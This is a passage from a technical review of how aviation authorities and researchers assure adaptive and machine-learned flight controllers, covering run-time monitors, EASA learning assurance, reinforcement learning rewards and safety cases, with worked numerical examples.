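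Other monitors track the aircraft rather than the learning. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller flies until the aircraft approaches a boundary, and then a simpler, trusted controller takes over. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal for upgrading control systems safely while they run. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and does not have to match the advanced one.

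The boundary depends on the recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines these as states from which the safety controller can take over and keep the safety conditions satisfied from then on. It also notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. A fault in the shared operating system removes that protection if it crashes the monitor or the safety controller.

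Suppose *x* must stay below 4 in the worked example, and the surface can deflect by at most 3. On the intact aircraft, full opposite deflection changes *x* by −6 per second, while the aircraft's own instability adds at most 4. The fallback can therefore recover from any state within the limit if it acts immediately. But if the adaptive controller has moved the surface fully the wrong way, *x* rises by up to 10 per second, or by about 1 during a 0.1-second delay, so the monitor has to switch when *x* reaches 3. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which designers shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible change multiplied by the time step.

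If damage halves *b*, full deflection contributes only −3 per second, and no controller can recover the aircraft once *x* exceeds 3. A monitor that switches at 3 is then too late. It would have to switch at about 2.4, and its designers could work out that threshold only if they knew *b*.

Researchers have recently tried to make such boundaries less rigid. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has several trusted controllers and determines during operation which states each can recover from. The system remained safe under injected faults and shielded a learned controller. Their application is path tracking by mobile robots, which, unlike aeroplanes in flight, can usually stop when the safe action is unclear. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*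 (2025), which applies Simplex to learned components, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

### A standard for run-time assurance

ASTM International has turned this architecture into a standard for drones, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies to any "complex function", including adaptive and machine-learned controllers, that has not been through the usual assurance process. It may also suit some uses in piloted aircraft.

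The standard calls for four trusted components. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which output to use, and one or more recovery functions supply a safe alternative. The designer must also define two boundaries. If the system crosses the outer one, the protection has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the recovery early enough to prevent that. In the worked example, the outer boundary is 4 and the inner one is 3.

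Several clauses of the ASTM standard could go almost directly into a specification for an adaptive controller. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor to the completed recovery, prevent harmful transients during switching, and detect failures of the protective components. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth. Designers should not use the method to make up for a poorly designed function. The standard leaves the numbers to each project.

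According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the protective components need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a faulty adaptive controller could cause a catastrophe, the monitor and the recovery function must meet Level A. Using them still saves work if they are much simpler than the adaptive controller. The standard also aims to let developers update the complex function after approval without repeating most of the certification.

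The standard defines coverage as the set of operating points at which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The designer must show both before flight, and may use the system only within its coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues write that developers should fill any gap with new monitors and recovery functions, or prohibit operation there. A developer can prohibit flight at certain altitudes or speeds, but cannot prevent damage this way. Without a model of the damaged aircraft, the designer cannot show that any recovery function would work, so severe damage lies outside the coverage, and the standard does not specify what should happen there.

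### Run-time assurance on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most realistic tests so far, on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flew learned combat agents. In September 2024, the Guardrails system supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system completed all 14 test points in five flights.

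Guardrails does not wait for a boundary and then switch. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. Let *h* be the smallest safety margin along that predicted path. The system then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·backup, with λ = e^(−β·h)

where β is a positive number that sets how late the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the authority when *h* is 3, half when *h* is 0.7, and all of it when *h* is zero. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and regains it by turning away from the limit.

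The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both, although it bobbed near the limits. It exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their model, which represented the response to a g-command as a simple lag when the real response was more complicated. A larger margin or a better model could remove the overshoot.

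The rest of the model was also simple, treating the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack, sideslip or wind. Singletary and colleagues state that the safety assurances depend on the choice of model, but cite research suggesting that simplified models can be good enough in practice. The flights support this for an intact F-16 whose ordinary flight controller reliably turned commanded roll rates and g-forces into control-surface movements. An adaptive controller for damage would replace or correct that ordinary controller, so Guardrails' assumption that it works would no longer be justified.

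The radius of the turn is V²/(g·tan φ), where V is the speed and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second, a bank of 60 degrees gives a radius of 2.4 kilometres. If damage limited the bank to 30 degrees, the radius would be 7.1 kilometres, and a system still using the 2.4-kilometre figure would intervene far too late.

### When the fallback is worse than the adaptive controller

Suppose that damage reduces *b* to 0.3 and the adaptive controller's gain reaches its limit of −6. The term 1 + b·k_x is then −0.8, so the aircraft is stable, though it responds much more slowly than the reference model. The monitor detects a gain at its limit and a large error, so it switches to the fixed controller, which has a gain of −2.5. The term becomes +0.25, and any deviation now doubles about every three seconds. The switch meets the monitor's requirement but removes the only controller that could keep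 the aircraft stable.

This happens whenever *b* is between 0.17 and 0.4. Freezing the gains at −6 would be safer here, but it would be wrong if a faulty sensor had driven them there. A trusted controller that could handle every damaged aircraft would solve the problem, but then the adaptive controller would hardly be needed for safety.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. Designers can therefore use fallbacks that work well but are hard to verify. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. But to check that a command will avoid a collision, the system still has to predict where the aircraft will go.

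Test programmes often use a safety pilot instead. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew for two decades with an adaptive neural network and a safety pilot ready to take over if the network behaved badly. They also describe an adaptive autopilot backed up first by an automatic recovery function and then by the pilot. A pilot can take over without equations, but only if the aircraft responds to manual control.

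A drone, unlike an airliner, can end its flight deliberately as a fallback. In the German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project, a study of low-altitude cargo drones, the system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a boundary, so that it does not come down in a populated area. A drone that falls from 150 metres at a forward speed of 30 metres per second travels at most about 170 metres forward before it hits the ground, ignoring wind and lift. Engineers can calculate the buffer needed beyond the boundary with little knowledge of how the drone responds to its controls, although they must make sure that it falls and does not glide. For the poorly modelled drones that Nguyen describes, ending the flight may be the most practical fallback.

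### Rushby's objection to switching

The controller that Wilkinson and colleagues analyse switches to its learned gains only after a trigger, and Rushby considers this kind of switchover impossible to certify. Rushby also discusses a controller that adapts all the time and is certified only for the undamaged aircraft, but this brings back the difficulties of verifying a controller that keeps changing.

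He prefers a less dramatic use of adaptation, for trim and gain schedules, which is a form of Simplex. The monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, and the conventional controller takes over when the aircraft reaches the limit that function sets. This does not solve the problem of damage, because the crew would need to remove the limit when the conventional controller could no longer control the aircraft, and there would have to be a way to decide when to do so.

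He also suggests a monitor that keeps the adaptation small. In the worked example, a fixed gain of −2.5 with a learned correction of at most 1 either way gives gains from −3.5 to −1.5. At any constant gain in this range, the intact aircraft's loop gain could more than double, or fall to a third, before the loop became unstable. This satisfies the customary 6 dB gain margin, but the phase margin at the strongest gain is about 42 degrees, below the customary 45. The controller can match the desired response only while *b* is at least 1.43, a loss of 29%, so a limit tight enough to protect the intact aircraft leaves little room to help a badly damaged one.

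Rushby mentions removing this limit in a "Hail Mary" situation, which again needs a trigger. However, a trigger that widens a limit is less dangerous than one that replaces the controller. If a false alarm allowed k_x to reach −6 on the intact aircraft, the gain margin would fall to about 2 dB, but the loop would remain stable at any constant gain in the range. Engineers have a good model of the intact airliner, so they can simulate false alarms. With one false alarm per 100,000 flight hours, no more than one in 10,000 could be allowed to end in a catastrophe, and about 30,000 simulated false alarms without a loss would support a rate that low. If the trigger failed to act on a damaged aircraft, the crew would still have the conventional controller and its small correction.

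Rushby's objection therefore seems too strong for a design that only relaxes a limit and keeps the conventional controller running. It remains convincing where a wrong decision would take something away from the crew during an emergency, as the fault-detection system on Flight 903 did.

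## How do aviation authorities set criteria for behaviour that was learned rather than specified?

A limit of −6 on a learned gain restricts a controller but does not specify what it should do at each moment. A function trained on examples instead of written as explicit rules also lacks this specification, even if it does not adapt in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on ways to approve such functions since at least 2020.

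In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) writes that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements", the usual process of deriving software requirements from aircraft requirements. EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the equivalent, for learned functions, of the development assurance that applies to ordinary software.

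### Data in place of detailed requirements

In an ordinary gain schedule, every entry is a small requirement. A reviewer can ask why the gain at 80 knots is 0.3 and check the calculation. If a neural network supplies the gain instead, the training data determine its value, so a batch of speeds recorded in the wrong units does the same harm as a wrong requirement.

EASA therefore wants evidence about the data. Aviation Today (2021) was already quoting the agency on the need for correct and representative data, and for models that also work on data they have not seen. EASA developed much of the method with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds neural networks for autopilots. EASA (2021) shows the steps in a W-shaped diagram, which adapts the V shape engineers use for ordinary development:

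1. Write requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect and manage the data.
3. Decide how the training will work.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the result of the training.
6. Implement the model in the form that will fly.
7. Verify that version and integrate it.
8. Check the data and the learning independently.
9. Verify the component against its requirements.

Steps 5 and 7 are separate because the flight computer may store the weights with fewer digits, for example, which can change the output.

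The developer first has to declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned function is meant to work, because the data must be representative of those conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, derives this domain from a description of how operators will use the system, the conditions the whole system will encounter, and a breakdown of its functions. EASA sets objectives without prescribing tools for meeting them, so the framework also supplies its own processes.

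EASA calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the agency's latest guidance. It is a weak proxy by itself, because the aircraft being inside the domain shows that the function was supposed to handle the situation, but not that its output was right.

### A worked requirement

The invented aircraft from the beginning shows what a complete set of criteria might look like. Its total delay is 0.1 seconds, and its aileron effect *b* rises from 10 at 60 knots to 40 at 120 knots. A frozen network uses the flight condition to produce an estimate of *b*, called b̂, and the controller sets its gain to K = 6/b̂. If the estimate is right, K·b is 6 and the gain margin is about 9 dB.

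Two ordinary requirements limit how wrong the estimate can be. The loop becomes unstable when K·b reaches about 17, so a 6 dB margin requires K·b to stay below 8.5, and the estimate can be at most 29% too low. If the roll rate must also settle at 70% or more of the command, K·b must be at least 4.7, and the estimate can be about 28% too high. An error limit of 25% satisfies both requirements.

| Element | Sample requirement (invented numbers) |
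|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Intact aircraft, 60 to 120 knots, up to 10,000 feet, flaps up or down, any permitted loading, no ice |
| Data | At least 50 measured flight conditions in each of 240 combinations of speed, altitude, flap setting and loading |
| Performance | The estimate is within 25% of the measured *b* in at least 99.9% of flight conditions |
| Acceptance criterion | No larger error in 3,000 flight conditions, drawn at random from expected operation and kept out of training |
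| Robustness | An airspeed error of 2 knots changes the estimate by at most 10% |
| Monitoring | Eight or more errors above 25% in 3,000 conditions in service start an investigation |

Engineers who know the delay and the roll damping can derive the 25% limit without knowing *b* in any flight condition. They get the value of *b* in each condition from the data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) covers the same step from a system safety objective to a model performance target.

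By the calculation used earlier for simulated flights, 3,000 error-free conditions support the 99.9% figure with 95% confidence. But a combination of speed, altitude, flaps and loading that makes up a thousandth of operation would account for only about three of those conditions. Requiring 300 error-free conditions in each of the 240 combinations would take 72,000 measurements, or 200 flight hours at ten seconds each. A drone operator could manage that, although measurements from one flight share the same weather and loading, so they provide less information than the same number of independent measurements.

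The 99.9% figure would also be far too low for errors that could destroy the aircraft. In this example, the loop becomes unstable only if the estimate is about 65% too low, so an error that large would need a separate, much stricter requirement.

### How much can a good result on the training data show?

Among EASA's objectives, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a model can perform in new conditions than it did on its training data. A textbook version applies when training selects one of N possible models using *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence,

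true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With 12,000 training examples, the formula's second term is 0.96, so the formula cannot rule out a 96% error rate for a network that made no mistakes in training. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 110 million examples.

A test on separate data avoids this because the network is already fixed, so N is 1. The same formula gives a limit of 2.2% after 3,000 error-free tests, and the exact calculation for zero errors gives 0.1%. This works only if the test data stay separate. If engineers retrain the network after each failed test and reuse the same 3,000 conditions, those conditions gradually become training data.

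EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on methods for testing generalisation, data completeness and robustness. The project published an interim report in May 2023, and EASA used early results in its guidance. Developers still have to choose a method and justify it for their own model.

### Checking the conditions between the tests

For some networks, engineers can close the gaps between the tested speeds with a proof. Let *v* be 0 at 60 knots and 1 at 120 knots. If the aileron effect grows with the square of the speed, then

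b = 10·(1 + v)²

A very small network with one hidden neuron could estimate this as

b̂ = 10 + 25·v + 10·max(0, v − 0.5)

The last term is zero below 90 knots and grows above it, so the network's output consists of two straight lines. Comparing each line with the curve shows that the estimate's largest error is 4.2%, at 72 knots. An airspeed error of 2 knots changes the estimate by at most 8.3%, which meets the robustness requirement. Both results hold for every speed in the range.

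A network with 50 such neurons could have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, about a million billion. The solver Reluplex avoids examining most of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes it as the first of its kind designed for deep neural networks. Reluplex's developers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

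Such a proof still needs a statement of the right answer, which in the example was the formula for *b*, a small plant model. If the real ailerons lose effect near the top of the speed range because the wing twists, the proof remains valid but the estimate is wrong. Engineers without a reliable formula can prove that the network's output changes smoothly or stays within limits, but they need measurements to show that it is accurate.

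### Monitoring after approval

EASA asks applicants how they will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. For the network above, the operator could compare the estimated aileron effect with the measured one. At the permitted error rate of 0.1%, the operator should expect about three errors in 3,000 conditions. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many would be a reasonable sign that something had changed.

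This kind of monitoring suits slow changes, such as wear or operation in a new climate. It is much too slow for sudden damage, and it produces little information in smooth cruise, when the ailerons hardly move.

Damage also makes the domain hard to declare. The table limits the network to an intact aircraft, but no operator can stop a collision from taking the aircraft outside that domain. If the ailerons lose half their effect, the network still gives the estimate for an intact aircraft, which is now twice the true value. Including damage in the domain would require data from damaged aircraft, which brings back the problem of checking a simulation of one. EASA's suggested questions for applicants cover abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, so a developer can't simply leave damage out.

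*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists unusual equipment failures, rare weather and incomplete sensor data as conditions that may change a model's behaviour. High average accuracy doesn't make up for not knowing how the model behaves in them.

### The European rules in 2026

EASA's first guidance of this kind, published in December 2021, covered systems that assist people. Issue 02, published in March 2024, extended it to systems that cooperate with people and carry out some actions under their oversight. EASA called Issue 02 a first set of usable objectives and said it was not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

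EASA nevertheless reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for a design with unusual features. The aircraft examples in Issue 02 are visual landing guidance, suggestions for radio frequencies, automatic taxiing and a virtual assistant for the pilot, none of which is a controller that stabilises an aircraft in flight.

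On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It presents them as a response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this work, bases it on Issue 02. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments. A second proposal was still to come, and EASA was moving towards requirements for individual areas of aviation.

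The guidance first covered reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), this issue also adds symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicit facts and rules, and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Any requirements the issue sets for reinforcement learning are still proposals, so a manufacturer cannot yet treat them as a settled route to approval.

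EASA sorts systems into levels by the role left to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. This scale fits a flight controller awkwardly, because a pilot can disconnect a controller that moves the ailerons 50 times a second but cannot oversee each movement. The level also does not depend on whether the controller's parameters change in flight.

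According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes in Issue 03 to reduce the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This could matter for controllers meant to save damaged aircraft, because ordinary certification gives no credit for the accidents a function prevents. But the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. A controller with enough authority to rescue an aircraft can usually also destroy it, so it would probably not qualify.

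The same post describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. A developer could run a learned controller this way on ordinary flights, without connecting it to the control surfaces. This would show which commands the controller would have given, but not how the aircraft would have responded.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA started formal work on the subject in about 2022, somewhat later than EASA. EASA writes general objectives first, whereas the FAA learns from individual applications. It handles these through issue papers, which record how the agency and an applicant will resolve a particular certification problem.

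Both approaches have drawbacks for a controller without precedent. An EASA applicant knows what kinds of evidence to prepare but has to supply the numerical criteria. An FAA applicant may agree on numerical criteria with the agency for one aircraft, but that agreement may not help the next applicant, whose aircraft behaves differently. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics still described both agencies as developing their guidance.

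A common industry standard might reduce these differences. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, with SAE International. In EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), working group members from EASA, Airbus and the engineering company KBR discuss how the standard corresponds to EASA's concept paper and how to define the operating environment and performance requirements.

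The working group had aimed to publish in June 2026, but slides from that month by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. The group also planned an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027. The first edition is therefore unlikely to answer most questions from developers of learned controllers.

### Frozen models and learning in operation

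The method described so far depends on the model staying the same, because the 3,000 tests are evidence about one set of weights. EASA's guidance up to Issue 02 covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes models that continue to learn in operation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance likewise distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which change.

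The reason is that nobody can predict exactly how the system will behave, as Wilkinson and colleagues said of adaptive controllers. A European research call on air traffic management, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS, made the same point in about 2019.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by having the system learn only between flights. The aircraft records data, engineers retrain the model on the ground, and the new version flies only after it has passed the tests. This keeps much of the benefit of learning for an intact drone with poorly known dynamics, but it doesn't help an aircraft that loses part of a wing in mid-flight.

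Freezing the weights may also fail to stop a controller from adapting in flight. Suppose engineers train a network on simulated aircraft with many different values of *b*, and give it a memory of recent commands and responses. With fixed weights, it can still detect from that memory that the ailerons have lost half their effect, and command larger deflections. Its response then depends on the flight so far, as an adaptive controller's does.

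Likewise, the adaptation law derived earlier has fixed equations, and only its stored gains change. A definition of "frozen" that covers the weights but ignores the memory would therefore treat two very similar controllers differently.

A more useful requirement would limit the network's memory. If the network receives only the last two seconds of measurements and keeps nothing else, two aircraft with identical software cannot start to behave differently over a month. Testers can also load any two-second history and check the output. However, two seconds of steady flight may contain too little movement to reveal the aileron effect, so the network could lose what it had inferred about the damage.

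### Why a reward is not a requirement

A reward in reinforcement learning resembles a specification in that it defines which outcomes are better, but it can allow trade-offs that a safety rule would forbid. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, gives a typical example. Its agent earns reward for keeping aircraft near their routes, keeping them apart, and avoiding excessive or oscillating commands. A safety rule would set a minimum distance between aircraft. If a reward adds such terms together, the agent can score higher by allowing slightly less separation, provided it gains enough on the other terms.

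The same trade-off can occur in a flight controller. Suppose controller A loses 10 points per flight for tracking errors and never crashes in training. Controller B loses only 8 points for tracking errors but crashes once in a thousand flights, with a penalty of 1,000 points. B's average loss is about 9, so training selects B. The penalty would have to exceed about 2,000 points for training to select A. If B crashed once in a billion flights, the penalty would have to exceed about two billion points, and training would almost certainly never include a crash for the algorithm to learn from.

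Many algorithms also discount later rewards, which can hide delayed harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a crash ten seconds later counts for less than 1% of its stated penalty.

Even a reward without a crash term can produce an unsafe controller. Take the one-variable aircraft with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and a reward that subtracts

x² + ρ·u²

at each moment, where ρ sets the cost of moving the control surface. For this simple case, control theory gives the exact gain that perfect training would find:

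k_x = −(a + √(a² + b²/ρ)) / b

With ρ = 0.27, the gain is about −2.5, the ideal value in the earlier example, and with ρ = 0.01 it is −10.5. In a simulator without delay, the second controller is also stable and corrects errors faster. The real aircraft has a delay of 0.1 seconds, which makes the loop unstable at gains beyond about −7.5, so the aircraft goes out of control with the second controller. Both rewards look reasonable, and a reviewer could not predict this from reading them.

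Engineers therefore need to write acceptance criteria separately from the reward. They can do this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold and when. For example, a criterion could require that after a command of 1, *x* comes within 0.1 of the command within a second and stays there for the next ten seconds. A computer can score a recorded flight by subtracting the largest error in those ten seconds from 0.1, and the flight passes if the score is positive.

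If the error is 0.05 for 9.9 seconds and 0.3 for a tenth of a second, the average error is only 0.053, but the score is −0.2 and the flight fails. Designers can include such a score in the reward, as long as they still check the finished controller against the original statement.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines this notation with conformal prediction in a case study of reinforcement learning control. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that can use the errors recorded in test flights to set a limit on the error in the next flight. If engineers record the largest error in each of 99 flights and take the fifth-highest value, the largest error in the next flight has at least a 95% probability of being at or below that value. The calculation makes no assumption about the controller's structure, but it requires the next flight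 to come from the same population as the 99. This condition fails if all 99 flights were simulated and the next one is in an aircraft.

### How the simulator brings back the missing model

Engineers often propose reinforcement learning for systems that are hard to describe with equations, but the developer usually needs a plant model before training can start. An untrained agent begins by trying poor actions and may need thousands of flights to improve, so its early training usually has to take place in a simulator built from that model.

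Errors in that model then become part of the controller. Training in a simulator with no delay produced the gain of −10.5. Simulating half the real delay, 0.05 seconds, would not have exposed the fault, because the loop remains stable at that delay up to a gain of about −15. The controller would also have passed a test on 10,000 new simulated flights, with excellent scores, because those flights would have omitted the delay too. In learning assurance terms, the test data would have been independent of the training data but not representative of the aircraft.

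*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) acknowledges that the real aerodynamics of a fast military interceptor can differ considerably from the simulated ones, which weakens any argument based on sufficient gain or phase margin. A nonlinear system can also be unstable at a flight condition where its linear approximation passes every stability check. The paper therefore calls for extensive random simulation before a flight test. Such simulation can expose this instability, but only within the range of aerodynamics the engineers decide to simulate.

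Developers commonly respond by varying the simulator during training. If *b* ranges from 0.5 to 2 and the delay is 0.1 seconds, any constant k_x between about −7.5 and −2 keeps the loop stable at both ends of the range. Training an agent on the whole range therefore favours gains in that interval. The range of simulated aircraft then serves as an uncertainty set and needs the same justification as it would for a conventional controller.

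Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary machine learning in that the agent produces its own data by acting. A network that estimates *b* learns from a fixed set of measurements, so a reviewer can count how many lie in each part of the domain. A reinforcement learning agent, however, spends less time near a stall as it improves, so later versions of the controller may have had hardly any recent practice in recovering from one. A requirement of 50 examples in each part of the domain would have to apply to the starting conditions of training and test flights, and to the final controller as well as the early ones.

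### Proposals for learned controllers

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, proposed guidelines for air transport operations because EASA's guidance at the time did not cover reinforcement learning. The guidelines take account of how critical and autonomous an application is. Under this principle, a flight controller would face some of the strictest requirements, since it acts by itself and its failure can be catastrophic. It also raises questions about delay and stability that an agent for planning operations may not.

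*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a six-stage process for building a safety argument around a trained agent. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding, which differs considerably from an aircraft because an aircraft cannot simply stop.

Other researchers change the controller so that conventional criteria apply again. The interceptor study compares a learned controller with a conventional controller in which learning only adjusts the gains. The second performed worse, but engineers could limit the adjustments so that the gains always leave adequate margins in the linear model. According to the study, this should allow a certification procedure similar to the present one. The lower performance is a fair trade if the linear model is good, but a poor model makes the margins as unreliable as they would be for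 any fixed controller.

*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) pairs a trained network with a stronger conventional part, a sliding-mode controller. In a simulation of an F-18 research aircraft, the network predicts the control movements for a manoeuvre, and the sliding-mode controller corrects the remaining error. A separate filter caps the network's authority and limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. In simulated recoveries from upsets, the combination gave the best overall compromise of the controllers in the study.

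Sliding-mode control pushes against the error with a fixed strength, whatever the size of the error. For one variable, let *e* be the error, *w* the disturbance that the network has failed to cancel, and *k* the strength of the correction:

de/dt = w − b·k·sign(e)

If *b·k* is larger than the largest possible *w*, the error always shrinks. With *b* = 2, *k* = 1.5 and *w* no larger than 1, an error of 1 disappears within half a second. If damage halves *b*, this takes up to two seconds. If *b* falls below 0.67, the correction may be too weak to overcome *w*. The F-18 study derives a similar relationship between the learning error, the disturbance and the controller's strength, and shows that the aircraft stays within a region around the desired motion even when the control surfaces reach their limits.

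An engineer can turn this into a requirement that the network's uncancelled error must not exceed 1 and that the aircraft must keep at least a third of its normal control effect, plus some reserve. The requirement doesn't refer to the network's reward or weights. Checking the error limit still takes measurements or a trustworthy simulation, as with Tiwari's proof for an adaptive network. The conventional part of the controller tolerates prediction errors up to that limit, so the training simulator can be less accurate than it would have to be if the network flew alone.

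### Has an authority approved a controller that learns in flight?

In 2018, Nguyen knew of no certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace. It is not clear whether any civil authority has since approved a controller that learns in flight. EASA's September 2026 account of AI in aviation lists help for aircrew and air traffic controllers, flight operations support, drone operations, predictive maintenance and the analysis of safety data, but mentions no controller that learns in flight. The military flights of learned agents set no precedent for civil approval.

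Progress with frozen functions has been easier to see. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026. The system's safety would then be assessed continuously in service. People can label recorded images or tracks and count how many aircraft such a system misses. An applicant whose controller learns in flight would have to agree on special conditions with EASA or an issue paper with the FAA, and would have no comparable set of correct answers to offer.

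## Can a safety argument make up for an incomplete specification?

An applicant without a set of correct answers to test against could present an authority with a safety case, an explicit argument that states what the applicant claims about safety, what must be true of the aircraft for the claim to hold, and why the tests and analyses support the claim. Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues quote a 2007 definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which describes a safety case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will operate as intended in a defined environment. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before approval.

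### Rushby's case for an explicit argument

DO-178B lists the evidence developers must produce but does not explain why that evidence shows an aircraft is safe. Rushby thinks the people who write such a standard work out a general safety case in their debates but usually don't write it down. Leaving it unwritten does little harm while new systems resemble old ones. But if a system is different, its developers can meet every objective without anyone noticing that the list is incomplete.

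His example is a Level A objective on test coverage. Developers must derive tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the branches in the code. This checks the code, but it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. Replacing these tests with another method may preserve the first benefit and lose the other two. Developers of adaptive controllers would probably have to replace several of the usual methods, so they would run this risk more often.

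Rushby also considers DO-178B's early focus on correctness unsuitable for adaptive systems, because their designers deliberately leave some behaviour to be learned in flight. He wants developers to show that the finished software preserves safety, even if nobody can specify its exact output.

There is little experience to base a standard on for software that has to work in rare emergencies. Rushby proposes doing part of the checking in flight, which he calls "just-in-time certification". A safety case shows that a system meets its claim as long as certain assumptions hold, so a monitor can check whether they still hold. Rushby expects this to work better than monitoring the software requirements, which are often too local to reveal a problem with the whole system.

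He illustrates this with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The crew found some fuel tanks critically low and diverted to Amsterdam. Both fuel computers had reported faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send its commands, and the backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. A monitor checking the assumption that the computer in control can send its commands would have detected the problem. But some assumptions, such as one about the shape of a damaged wing, are hard to check with sensors.

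### What the York study proposed

In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, a University of York study for NASA, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) describe what safety arguments for adaptive avionics might look like. They suggest calling a system adaptive if a conventional safety argument about it could be misleading. Their main example is a neural network whose software meets Level A, although nobody has shown that what it learned is safe.

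They divide an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. A conventional controller can already provide the normal behaviour, so they expect adaptation to be useful mainly for keeping the aircraft safe when a conventional controller would not. The central claim is that the adaptive controller does this without adding risk.

Engineers can support the claim by showing that the aircraft is at least as safe with the adaptive controller as with a conventional one. Wherever the conventional controller is safe, the adaptive one must behave almost the same way, and its emergency functions must not interfere. Engineers can check this by running both controllers through the same situations and comparing the results.

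The other way uses the principle in British safety law that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. They also have to show that the benefit can't be obtained without adaptation, which is a useful test of whether the project needs an adaptive controller.

The side-by-side comparison provides no correct answer for situations the conventional controller cannot handle. For those situations, the York team relies on simulations of assumed damage, and they asked NASA for guidance on defining or validating the assumptions. Their safety argument therefore depends on the same missing knowledge of the aircraft as a specification would.

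Alexander and colleagues also propose measuring how much an adaptive controller achieves by comparing the worst condition it can handle with the worst that any controller could handle. In the worked example, the lower limit on the control effect *b* is 1.2 for the fixed controller and 1/3 for any controller, so an adaptive controller that works down to 0.83 covers about 43% of the gap. They warn that no simple measure is likely to capture this properly, because the difficulty does not rise evenly across the gap.

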